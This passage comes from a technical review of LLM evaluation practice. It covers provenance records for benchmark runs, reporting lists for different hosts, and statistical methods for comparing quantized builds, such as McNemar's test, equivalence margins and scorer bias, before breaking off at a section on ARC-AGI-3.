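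Batzner and colleagues kept the list of named fields short by setting three conditions. A field had to appear already in some evaluation framework or published result, most contributors had to consider it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they had to expect that others could supply it. Everything else went into the free-form section or was left out of the schema. Judging by the quantization experiments, precision probably meets the second condition. The third is harder to meet, because many of the imported results come from papers that never state the precision used.

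The recommended identifier for a record combines the test name, the model name and the record's date. If two contributors use the same model name for a bf16 run and a 4-bit run, their identifiers differ only in the date, and a reader comparing the two builds cannot tell from the named fields why the scores disagree.

Reviewers of the schema have noticed this problem. The *Review summary* from the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, lists comments on version 0.2.2 and had 79 open items in July 2026. One reviewer asks what should happen when the same model runs with different settings. Another proposes requiring a field for the type of deployment and, unless the weights are closed, a link to them. A link to the exact file would identify the build even if nobody entered its precision.

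The optional companion file may be the most useful part of the format. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public evaluation suite, and compared the new scores with the official ones question by question. On one test, the official replies from the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real replies with low scores. On another, the same procedure had selected different questions because a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows. Average scores alone would not have revealed either problem. Batzner and colleagues concede that without details of how a model was served, a discrepancy found in their records may remain unexplained.

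### Evaluation Cards and the gap between developers and third parties

Filling in a record helps only if readers notice what it lacks. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, present a website that displays results from Every Eval Ever together with descriptions of the tests and warnings about missing information. It covers 5,816 models and 635 tests. The warnings come from four signals:

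| Signal | What it checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature and token limit; for agents, also the evaluation software, plan and limits | 96.5% of combinations of model, test and metric lack at least one |
| Completeness | 28 fields that document a test and its results | The median test has 10.7% of them |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and known risks of the test | 98.2% of model–test pairs have a single reporting party |
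| Comparability | Whether scores from different parties or setups diverge by more than 5% | 94 of 181 groups with several organisations do |

Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with independent evaluators on 180 model–test pairs that both had reported. The developers' records contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the independent evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

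This comparison is fairer than one between unrelated results, because the models and tests are the same on both sides. But it only counts what was entered in the database, so a temperature that a developer published in a PDF would count as missing if nobody transferred it. The field that separates the two groups, which records the evaluator's relationship to the developer, is also used inconsistently, and the maintainers still had an open issue about this in July 2026. The gap is probably real, but I would not rely on its exact size. It also doesn't independently confirm the 98% figure above, since both come from the same collection of records.

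The comparability finding needs similar care. In another count from the same paper, only 7.2% of the model–test pairs with more than one reporting party exceed the threshold, compared with 52% of the 181 groups. The threshold is also the same for every test and ignores sampling variation. If it means five percentage points, a test like GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, could exceed it by chance. In the extreme case where a model has an independent 50% chance on every question in both runs, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

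√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 198) ≈ 5.0 points

The reproducibility signal is the main limitation for precision and hardware. Reuel and colleagues say that it leaves out the seed, the hardware and whether the run was deterministic, and its required fields do not include precision either. A 4-bit run with a recorded temperature and token limit would therefore raise no warning. On the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition advises developers to document exactly the details that "raise your signals". An evaluator who did only that would have a record with no warnings that still did not identify the build.

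### Reporting lists for three kinds of host

The recommendations of Pape and colleagues go further. They ask for different information depending on how much of the configuration an evaluator controls:

| Host | What to report |
|---|---|
| Evaluator's own machines | Engine and version; exact model file and precision; hardware; decoding parameters; handling of the prompt and chat template; relevant optimisation settings; where possible, a container or a list of packages with fixed versions |
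| Managed provider | Provider; exact model identifier; date; all API parameters; any model revision or system fingerprint that the service reveals |
| Router | Router and API version; routing policy; the provider and model that handled each request, where available; whether retries or fallbacks were on; request parameters and response metadata |

Only the first list includes precision, presumably because a provider's customers cannot check it. They can still record the precision the provider states and label it as a claim. Pape and colleagues want evaluators to repeat important tests of managed services and to describe the results as time-dependent. Routed results are also time-dependent when the evaluator can fix neither the route nor the model revision.

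The self-hosted list leaves the evaluator to decide which optimisation settings are "relevant". Batch size and the precision of the attention cache do not appear by name. The experiments with 8-bit activations and quantized caches give good reasons to include both every time, even when they seem unimportant.

Pape and colleagues also suggest that leaderboards, where feasible, run each model in both a reference implementation and a fast engine and publish the difference. This would show readers how much a score depends on software, which no list of settings can do.

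### Official guidance on inference settings

Official documents mostly state broader principles. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on the draft NIST AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. The draft proposes voluntary practices to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) builds on that draft. NAAIMES is a network of ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, that until recently called itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The guidance takes three design principles from NIST: comparability, external validity and cost control. For comparability, it advises evaluators to always score models the same way, but says prompt format and "inference settings" may vary between models if the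 goal is to find out the best each can do.

The guidance does not list precision among its examples of inference settings. Its flexible rule also suits quantization tests poorly, because an evaluator who tuned the prompt for the 4-bit build but not for the original would be measuring the effects of the prompt and the quantization together. The advice to document every change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results is more useful here. NAAIMES places refusal testing outside the document's scope, so the guidance does not cover most of the safety comparisons in which quantized builds have behaved unpredictably.

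STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish with a new model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and drew it up with advice from 23 experts. It covers what an evaluation tests, how the developer conducts it and how the results inform decisions. Its first version deals only with chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared recent model reports with the standard. A description of how the developer conducts an evaluation could include precision, but Reuel and colleagues classify a log of each run's configuration as outside STREAM's scope.

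The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to an obligation. According to NAAIMES, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security Chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without knowing which weights, engine and settings produced the score. But the requirement, as NAAIMES summarises it, sets a standard without listing fields or mentioning precision. Canada's guidance is equally general on this point. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators document their metrics, datasets and protocols.

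These principles support recording precision but don't clearly require it. The detailed criteria in the NIST draft, STREAM and the Code may go further. Evaluators can add precision, hardware and engine version to any report that follows one of the three, without waiting for an official form to require them.

### Burden and confidentiality

Reuel and colleagues argue that filling in new checklists by hand duplicates work evaluators have already done for model documentation, and that few people have adopted such forms in the past. Every Eval Ever avoids these problems by accepting incomplete records and automatically converting the logs of common evaluation software. Because it accepts incomplete records, most fields about the run in its database are empty.

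The objection is strong for old results, because someone copying a score from a three-year-old paper cannot find out which GPU produced it. It is much weaker for new runs on an evaluator's own machine, where a script can copy most of the configuration from the launch command and logs into the record. Omitting the configuration can also be expensive later. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their database would cost roughly $221,000 to $368,000 at commercial model prices, not counting agents or repeated runs. Using a very cheap model and no judge would reduce the cost to about $4,100, but they consider that unrealistic.

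In biology, a detailed evaluation report might help someone misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses this risk with three levels of disclosure. High-level findings and results on public benchmarks can usually be public, in-depth methods go to trusted networks, and specific vulnerabilities and private datasets stay private. A number format or engine version gives an attacker almost no information about biology, so there seems to be little reason to withhold either from the public.

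Commercial secrecy is a better reason for leaving out these details. A provider's hardware and optimisations affect its costs, and it may not want competitors to know what it uses. An evaluator can respect that by writing "provider does not disclose" in the field. That entry is more informative than a blank or "unknown", which could also mean that the evaluator never asked. The EvalEval Coalition's reviewers have not yet settled when "unknown" is an acceptable entry.

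Publishing a model's replies to private test questions could leak the test. The Every Eval Ever format partly solves this problem because it can identify each question by a hash, a short code calculated from the question and its reference answer. Two evaluators who hold the same private test can then match their results item by item while publishing only hashes and scores.

### A record for the 4-bit rerun

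The table below is an invented example of the second evaluator's record for her 4-bit copy of the 30-billion-weight model. The last two columns show whether version 0.2.2 of the Every Eval Ever schema has a named field for each item, and whether the reporting list for self-hosted models includes it.

| Information | Entry | Every Eval Ever | List by Pape and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Independent evaluator | named field | no |
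| Date of run | 5 October 2026 | named field, optional | only for managed hosts |
| Test and software | 500 questions, lm-eval-harness 0.4.9 | named fields | no |
| Model | example-lab/example-30b-instruct | named field | yes |
| Weights file | example-30b-Q4_K_M.gguf from a third party, with checksum | free-form | yes |
| Weight precision | Q4_K_M, about 4.9 bits per weight | free-form | yes |
| Quantization method | llama.cpp's *quantize*; uploader does not say whether they used an importance matrix | free-form | not by name |
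| Activations and cache | 16-bit with some 8-bit steps; 16-bit cache | free-form | not by name |
| Hardware | One RTX 4090, 24 GB | free-form | yes |
| Engine | llama.cpp, with release number | named field | yes |
| Batching and caching | Batch size 1, prefix caching off | free-form | as optimisation settings |
| Prompt | Model's own chat template; log shows one start token | named field for the template | yes |
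| Decoding | Greedy, 2,048-token limit, repetition penalty off | named fields for temperature and limit | yes |
| Score | 431 of 500 (86.2%) | named field | no |
| Results per question | Companion file with checksum | named field, optional | recommended separately |

The checksum, a code calculated from the contents of a file, can be produced with one command and identifies the build better than any other entry. The first evaluator can use it to confirm that she has downloaded the same weights before she runs them on her larger machine. The entry for the quantization method is an example of how to record a gap, since it lists what is missing and who could supply it.

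If the second evaluator also rents an endpoint for a 16-bit comparison, that run needs its own record. She would enter "provider does not disclose" for the weights, hardware and batch size, and "bf16, according to the provider" for the precision. She would add the provider's model identifier and any system fingerprint, and the date, otherwise optional, would be required.

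## Statistical tests for comparing runs with different configurations

Complete provenance records show how two runs differed, but whether the difference matters depends on the claim being made. A pair of scores can be good enough to rank two models but useless for judging how quantization affected one of them.

### Builds, rankings and reproductions

| Claim | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
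| Two builds of a model behave alike | The same items, prompts, engine and scorer for both builds; the outcome of every item; a limit, set in advance, on the difference that will count as none |
| One model is better than another, although they ran under different configurations | A lead larger than the combined uncertainty from the choice of questions and from the configurations |
| A rerun has reproduced a published score | The same items, prompt format and scoring rule; the uncertainty of both scores; a limit set in advance |

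Comparing builds requires the most control, because the weights must be the only thing that changed. A ranking can hold even when configurations are badly matched, if the lead is large. The largest gap between engines that Pape and colleagues measured was 17.2 points, on an L40, so a 40-point lead would survive even if the engines shifted the two models' scores by that much in opposite directions.

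A reproduction does not need an identical configuration, since part of its purpose may be to test whether other machines give a similar score. But if the reproduction fails, the two scores are not enough to identify whether the cause is the original run, the rerun or the change of configuration.

### Pairing the answers

In bf16, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 180 of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit build complied with 139. A *paired comparison* matches the two runs prompt by prompt:

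| | 4-bit complied | 4-bit did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| bf16 did not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

An evaluator who had only the totals would have to treat the runs as independent samples. The standard error of the difference, its typical size from chance alone, would then be

√((0.45 × 0.55 + 0.3475 × 0.6525) ÷ 400) ≈ 3.4 points

But both runs used the same prompts. If the set happened to contain unusually effective jailbreaks, both rates would rise, and this shared luck cancels out in the difference. The 333 prompts with the same outcome in both runs add nothing to the shift, so the standard error depends mainly on the 67 flips:

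√(54 + 13 − (54 − 13)² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 2.0 points

The 10.3-point shift is 3.0 standard errors in an unpaired comparison and 5.2 in a paired one. The unpaired comparison would need about three times as many prompts to be as precise.

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the flips. If the 4-bit build were no more or less likely to comply than the original, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that 67 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 54 to 13. Kaya's exact calculation gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in two million.

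Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied the test to quantized models on a suite of 25,282 questions. Running Llama 3.1 8B's attention in FP8, including the cache, lowered its score by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19 points, so the drop was more than four standard errors. Without pairing, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points, and the same drop, at less than two standard errors, would have been hard to distinguish from noise. Common evaluation software prints a standard error for each run separately, which makes it easy to use the unpaired calculation.

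Their version of the test is one-sided, so it counts only evidence of a loss. This suits a check for lost accuracy but not a safety comparison, where a shift in either direction matters. For graded scores, which are not simply right or wrong, they use a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two runs' scores on randomly chosen questions and checks how often the swaps alone produce a shift at least as large as the real one.

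Pooling results can hide a shift. When Kaya pooled the forced-start results of his three models, the flips split 138 to 112 (p = 0.11), although those of Qwen2.5-3B alone split 68 to 33. To catch such shifts, Kübler and colleagues run three tests on a suite: one on the pooled flips, one on the largest single drop and one that combines the p-values. Flagging a build when any of the three tests gives a p-value below 5% could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%, though it usually stayed lower in their simulations.

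Such a check can leave out questions whose outcome stays the same across repeated runs. The team ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and 5,604 of them had the same outcome every time. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 flips in a 4-bit build. An evaluator with many builds to check could drop nearly half the test, but scores on the shortened version would not be comparable with published ones.

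### Flips without a shift

A large number of flips is weak evidence of a real effect. Kübler and colleagues compared these runs of Llama 3.1 8B with a bf16 run in vLLM on eight H100s:

| What changed | Answers that flipped | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same command again) | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.4% | 0.0 |
| A100s instead of H100s | 2.7% | +0.1 |
| Transformers instead of vLLM | 2.8% | +0.1 |
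| FP8 build | 8.7% | 0.0 |
| FP8 attention and cache | 9.0% | −0.8 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.7 |

The two FP8 rows have almost the same share of flips, but only one has a significant drop in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the number of flips has no natural null hypothesis. Even a harmless change produces some flips, and nobody knows in advance how many. The direction of the flips does have a natural null hypothesis, because without a real effect, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

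A *null build* is a build that the evaluator expects to behave like the original. Running it through the same prompts and scorer provides a reference for the number of label flips. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the labels of 3% to 10% of forced-start prompts without a significant shift in the rate. For Llama-3.2-3B, his percentages correspond to 57 changed labels out of 562, 32 in one direction and 25 in the other.

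The same model's 4-bit build changed 104 labels (18.5%) in that setting, split evenly between the two directions. On the jailbreak prompts, 16.8% of labels changed, but the rate fell by 10.3 points. An evaluator who ranked the two settings by the share of labels changed would have missed that the jailbreak prompts were the bigger problem.

Random sampling also adds to the flip count. For Qwen2.5-3B, two sampled runs of the same bf16 weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, and a bf16 run and a 4-bit run disagreed on 18.1%. The difference of 3.0 points has a 95% interval from −0.7 to +6.8, so most of the disagreement would have occurred without quantization.

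A build treated as a null may still change the model's behavior. Kaya's 8-bit Q8_0 build of Llama-3.2-3B had a compliance rate on jailbreak prompts 2.8 points lower than its 16-bit version (p = 0.027). This was one of four such comparisons, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest of the four p-values by four, which gives 0.11 here. The shift is probably noise, but an evaluator should test the null build's rate as well as count its flips.

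### Equivalence margins

A non-significant result can mean that two builds behave alike, or that the test was too small to detect a difference. To tell which, the evaluator sets an *equivalence margin* before the run, the largest shift that will count as no practical difference. The builds are equivalent if the whole 90% interval around the shift lies inside the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests (TOST) at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

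Kaya's margin was ±5 points. The last two intervals below are approximations from his published figures.

| Llama-3.2-3B compared with its 16-bit version | Shift | 90% interval | Significant | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, forced start, judge's labels | 0.0 | −3.0 to +3.0 | no | yes |
| 4-bit, forced start, human labels | +0.7 | −9.1 to +10.7 | no | no |
| Q4_K_M, jailbreak prompts | +2.5 | −0.3 to +5.3 | no | no |
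| 4-bit, jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −13.5 to −7.0 | yes | no |

The first two rows describe the same pair of runs. Kaya could show equivalence with the judge's labels for all 562 prompts but not with human labels for a sample, although the estimated shift was still close to zero. The Q4_K_M row matters to the second evaluator, who has a file of that type. Its shift was not significant, but the data don't quite rule out a rise of more than five points.

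A difference can also be statistically significant yet small enough to pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compares each model's results in English and Korean on 900 matched puzzles. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, and the paired equivalence test passed at a margin of ±10 points.

Researchers have to choose the equivalence margin by judgment, because no formula supplies it. A margin of five percentage points may be tolerable for a model that complies with 45% of jailbreak prompts, but it would allow the rate to more than triple for a model that complies with 2%. In their study of calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, Abbas and colleagues set the margin at 0.02. They chose a value between the average difference between two runs of the same configuration, 0.0035, and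 the 4-bit changes that had worried earlier researchers, which reached about 0.04. With this margin, 48 of 80 changes were equivalent to zero.

Narrow margins require many questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, estimates the number as

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d ÷ m)²

where d is the share of answers that flip and m is the margin, both as fractions. Halving the margin quadruples n. For a margin of ±2 points and the flip rates he found in published results, GPQA needs 749 questions and MMLU needs 2,164. MMLU is the easier test, but more of its answers flip.

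These figures are probably too low. Singh intends them to give an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero, but using 0.842 in the formula gives only about 60%, because an equivalent build can fail at either end of the margin. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives the intended 80% and raises the GPQA figure to about 1,040.

Few published comparisons are large enough to establish either a difference or equivalence. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Among community builds from 2023, 69% were neither significantly different from the original nor equivalent to it within two points. Among newer builds from one vendor, the figure was 78%. He also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had stated a margin in advance. His comparisons come from leaderboard submissions and a vendor's own tests, so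 they describe the published evidence, not quantization in general.

### What a 198-question test can detect

When only the total scores are available, the difference between two runs of GPQA Diamond can have a standard error of 5.0 points, as calculated earlier for a model that gets half the questions right. The difference then has to be about ten points to be significant at the 5% level.

With per-question results, the threshold depends on the number of flips:

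| Answers that flip | Flips | Least uneven split with p < 0.05 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 9 to 1 | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 20 | 15 to 5 | 5.1 points |
| 20% | 40 | 27 to 13 | 7.1 points |

If five or fewer questions flip between correct and incorrect across the two runs, the difference can't be significant at the 0.05 level, since even a 5 to 0 split has a p-value of 0.06. Good 4-bit builds usually lose about one point, which is two questions on GPQA Diamond, so a single run of that benchmark has little chance of detecting the loss.

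A comparison on GPQA cannot rule out a small loss. At the median flip rate Singh found for GPQA, 4.8%, the 90% interval extends 2.6 points on either side of the score difference, so it would not fit inside a margin of ±2 points even if the two scores were identical. With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of ±5 points, the test can show equivalence only if the scores differ by no more than two questions.

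Averaging repeated runs reduces part of this uncertainty. Epoch AI says that evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs of tests like GPQA Diamond. For a model that scores 77% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard deviation between sampled runs is at most √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198) ≈ 3.0 points. Averaging lowers this bound to 1.1 points with 8 runs and 0.5 with 32. That is enough for a claim about these 198 questions. A claim about graduate-level science in general also depends on which questions the test contains, and repeated runs cannot reduce that uncertainty.

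### Variation within and between configurations

On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3 4B scored 38.89% in llama.cpp and 34.85% in SGLang. Pape and colleagues ran each engine with twelve seeds, and each engine's score was the same for every seed. Treating the seeds as twelve independent measurements would give a standard error of zero and make the difference seem certain.

The engines certainly scored differently on those 198 questions, but the twelve runs are effectively copies of one run. If one engine was right and the other wrong on 20 questions, the eight-question gap would mean a split of 14 to 6. That gives a p-value of 0.12, so llama.cpp's lead might not carry over to other questions of the same kind.

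Seeds measure variation *within* a configuration. They cannot reveal a systematic difference *between* configurations, such as an extra start token that lowers every run by the same amount. If configurations differ with a standard deviation of τ, and runs within one differ with a standard deviation of σ, the average of k runs in a single configuration has a standard deviation of

√(τ² + σ² ÷ k)

The median spread across Pape and colleagues' six implementations was 3.3 points, which corresponds very roughly to a standard deviation between configurations (τ) of 1.3 points. If the standard deviation between runs in the same configuration (σ) is one point, a single run has a total standard deviation of 1.6 points, and averaging 16 runs in one configuration reduces this only to 1.3. Estimating τ requires runs in other configurations, and Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of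 variation separately.

The distinction can decide a ranking. Suppose that two models score 71% and 66% on the same 500 questions, and that exactly one of them is right on a quarter of the questions. The paired standard error is 2.2 points, so the five-point lead is significant if both models ran in the same engine, at least as a result for that engine. If they ran in different engines, the uncertainty becomes

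√(2.2² + 1.3² + 1.3²) ≈ 2.9 points

and the lead is only 1.7 standard errors. Pape and colleagues advise rerunning the comparison in one engine when nobody documented the original one.

Quantization adds another source of variation between configurations. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text, and a different sample produces a different build. Singh compared the two methods in eight combinations of model and test, using five samples for each. In five of the eight, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. A claim about a method therefore requires several builds, because rerunning one build many times doesn't measure the variation between samples.

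### Scorers whose errors change with precision

Pairing removes the luck of the questions but not the mistakes of the scorer. Abbas and colleagues describe these with a simple model. Let π be the true refusal rate at some precision. The detector's sensitivity s is the share of real refusals that it recognises, and its specificity c is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured rate is

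m = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

Suppose that the true refusal rate is 60% in both bf16 and 4 bits, and that specificity stays at 0.9. In bf16 the detector recognises 80% of refusals. The 4-bit build phrases some refusals differently, and the detector now recognises only 70%:

- bf16: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 52%
- 4-bit: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 46%

The measured refusal rate falls by six points even though the model refuses as often as before. A larger sample would only make this false difference more statistically significant.

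A detector with the same error rates in both runs is less dangerous. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, it would shrink every true change to 70% of its size (0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7), but it could not create a change or reverse one.

Such errors arose in the first keyword detector that Abbas and colleagues used, which searched the first 200 characters of a reply for phrases such as "I can't". It missed refusals from one model family that used a typographic apostrophe not in the phrase list, and some refusals that began only after a long preamble. On 90 replies labelled by two people, the detector found 33% of the refusals. This sample deliberately included 20 known failures; without them, the detector found 60%. A corrected version found 80%, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, found 95%.

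All the instruments showed refusal falling at 4-bit precision, but by different amounts. WildGuard measured an average fall of 4.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the corrected keyword detector and 3.6 for the human-calibrated estimate. About 2.6 of the 4.7 points came from replies that had become harmful, 1.0 from replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and 1.1 from detector errors.

For the calibrated estimate, Abbas and colleagues sorted replies into four groups by the results of the keyword detector and a second classifier, and assumed that the human labels within each group would not depend on precision. If harmful replies were 2.6 points less common within every group at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear. Estimates of this difference from their labelled sample range from −23 to +31 points, which is too wide to test the assumption. They suggest labelling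 the replies at both precisions wherever the outcome changed.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, because there are several ways to read off a model's choice. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the effect of 4-bit quantization on the same 2,000 two-option questions from HaluEval was:

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Each answer scored separately, average log-probability per token | +9.8 |
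| Each answer scored separately, total log-probability | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Options lettered A and B, original order | −13.6 |
| Options lettered A and B, average of both orders | −7.3 |

The average and the total can disagree because answers differ in length. A two-token answer at −2 per token has a total of −4 and an average of −2. A six-token answer at −1 per token has a total of −6 and an average of −1. The shorter answer therefore scores higher by total but lower by average.

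Lettered scoring is also affected by a model's preference for one position. HaluEval always lists the correct answer first, and SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in that order but 0.5% with the options reversed. Quantization to 4 bits changed how often each of the eight models chose the first option, by up to 11 points. Part of an apparent change in knowledge can therefore be a change in position preference.

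These disagreements are too large to be noise. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured by separate and lettered scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas measurement noise alone would have reduced it only to about 0.77. Abbas and colleagues recommend using separate scoring for small models and accepting an effect only if it holds under more than one version of the rule. Only one of the ten significant effects they found with the average rule also held under both alternatives.

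All eight models have fewer than two billion weights, and larger models may depend less on position. Changing the scorer can change the score a lot even when the model's text stays the same. In a small test on one 16-bit model, Singh changed only the filter that extracts the final answer, and the GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Identical configurations or tested equivalence

An evaluator could refuse to compare scores unless the configurations are identical, because configuration effects are hard to predict and do not transfer well. With a forced start, the 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B was equivalent to the original, but on jailbreak prompts it was clearly different. Kübler and colleagues found that vLLM and Transformers gave nearly identical scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% in vLLM, against 57.2% for the original, apparently because of a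 bug in vLLM. The same file's score fell much less in a spot check in Transformers.

Equivalence margins also add up across successive comparisons. If a 16-bit run in llama.cpp is within two points of one in vLLM, and the 4-bit build is within two points of the llama.cpp run, the 4-bit build could be as much as four points from the vLLM run.

The alternative is to accept any pair of configurations that passes an equivalence test. MLPerf, an industry benchmark of computing speed, takes a related approach and sets accuracy thresholds for the models it times. The strict rule would often forbid useful comparisons, because the second evaluator's card cannot hold the 16-bit weights and a provider's customers cannot choose the hardware. It would also forbid comparisons where the difference has been shown to be tiny. In Kübler and colleagues' four runs with unchanged weights, every score stayed within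 0.14 points of the original, and the 90% intervals were well inside ±0.5.

Tested equivalence is the better standard, provided that the claim covers only the model or build, the set of questions, and the margin used in the test. If nobody has run the test, the strict view is the safer default.

### A decision procedure

1. Write down the claim and the equivalence margin before looking at the scores.
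2. Check that both runs used the same items, prompt format, reply limit and scoring rule. If saved replies allow it, rescore both runs with one scorer.
3. Compare the provenance records and list every other difference. For a claim about quantization, only the weights may differ. Otherwise, add a run that isolates them.
4. With per-item results, calculate the paired shift, its 90% interval and McNemar's test, and report the flips in each direction. With totals alone, use the unpaired interval.
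5. For a ranking across configurations, add the variation between configurations to the uncertainty.
6. Where a detector or judge assigned the labels, have people check a sample of the flipped items without knowing which run produced them.

| Result | Outcome | What the evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| The interval lies inside the margin | Comparable | Equivalence on this test, with the margin |
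| The interval crosses the edge of the margin, and the evaluator has measured or can bound the effects of the configuration | Comparable with a stated uncertainty | The shift and its interval; a ranking only if the lead exceeds the uncertainty |
| The interval lies outside the margin, or the items or scorers differ beyond repair, or unknown settings could explain the gap | Not comparable | Separate scores; a measured shift counts as a finding about the two configurations |

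Suppose the headline run of the 30-billion-weight model answered 440 of 500 questions correctly, and the second evaluator's 4-bit rerun answered 431. Before the rerun, she chose a margin of ±5 points for deciding whether she had reproduced the score. Calculated from the totals, the shift is −1.8 points, with a 90% interval from −5.3 to +1.7. The lower end of the interval falls outside the margin, so she cannot conclude that she reproduced the score, only that the two scores are comparable with a stated uncertainty.

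The first evaluator then sends her per-question results. They show 35 flips, 22 from right to wrong and 13 from wrong to right. The paired interval runs from −3.7 to +0.1, which is inside the margin, so the scores are now comparable. The runs would not be comparable for a claim that 4-bit weights lowered the model's score by 1.8 points, because the engine, the GPU and the batch size also changed.

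## Rules for reporting headline and supplementary results

Even if a comparison shows that scores of 88.0% in bf16 and 86.2% in 4 bits are close enough for some purpose, they still come from different run configurations. If a table labels one as the other, even by accident, readers will attribute a score to a configuration that never produced it.

### How a rerun takes the headline's place

Teams sometimes mix precisions in a results table to fill a gap. Suppose a team has bf16 scores for nine of ten tests, and running the tenth would occupy four data-centre GPUs for a day. A colleague has already run that test on a 4-bit build, so the team enters his score and plans to replace it later. If nobody does, the table wrongly reports a 4-bit score as bf16.

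A rerun can also overwrite an older score. An evaluator who gets a disappointing result looks for a fault, finds a wrong setting, reruns the test and pastes in the new number. The correction may be sound, but people are less likely to look for faults in a score they like, so a series of sound corrections can still push the scores in a table upwards.

Published scores change in ways that outsiders cannot interpret. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) takes most of its evidence from archived snapshots of OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A mathematics score for Fable 5.1, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured Anthropic, whose scores on a health test rose.

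OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model checkpoint, the surrounding software and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by late changes, because configurations often change in the days before a launch. The snapshots are consistent with both OpenAI's explanation and benchmaxxing.

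The third route is quotation. People often quote a number from a table in a news story or on a slide without the footnote that explains how it was obtained.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem in clinical trials. A trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, hospital visits and pain scores, and the researchers specify the important ones in advance. *Outcome switching* means reporting different outcomes without disclosing the change. If a treatment has no effect and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%. A researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the results can therefore often report a statistically significant result even when the treatment has no effect.

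Under the CONSORT statement, a reporting standard for trials, authors should define their prespecified outcomes completely and may change them later if they report the changes and give reasons.

Five leading medical journals endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines, but their endorsement evidently did little to enforce them. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in these journals. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the prespecified primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The team found discrepancies that called for a correction letter in 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

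Choosing a configuration after seeing the scores gives an evaluator the same freedom, and because reruns cost much less than trials, she can discard many more attempts. Outsiders are also less likely to notice. Goldacre and colleagues could compare each paper with a protocol or registry entry, whereas Forlini had to rely on web archives and a draft OpenAI had given to journalists. Evaluation Cards, a website that flags missing information about evaluations, does not fill this gap, because Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems.

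### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, one of the year's most widely quoted scores lost its label. The score came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, reported Astra's results under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A *harness* is the software around a model that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step.

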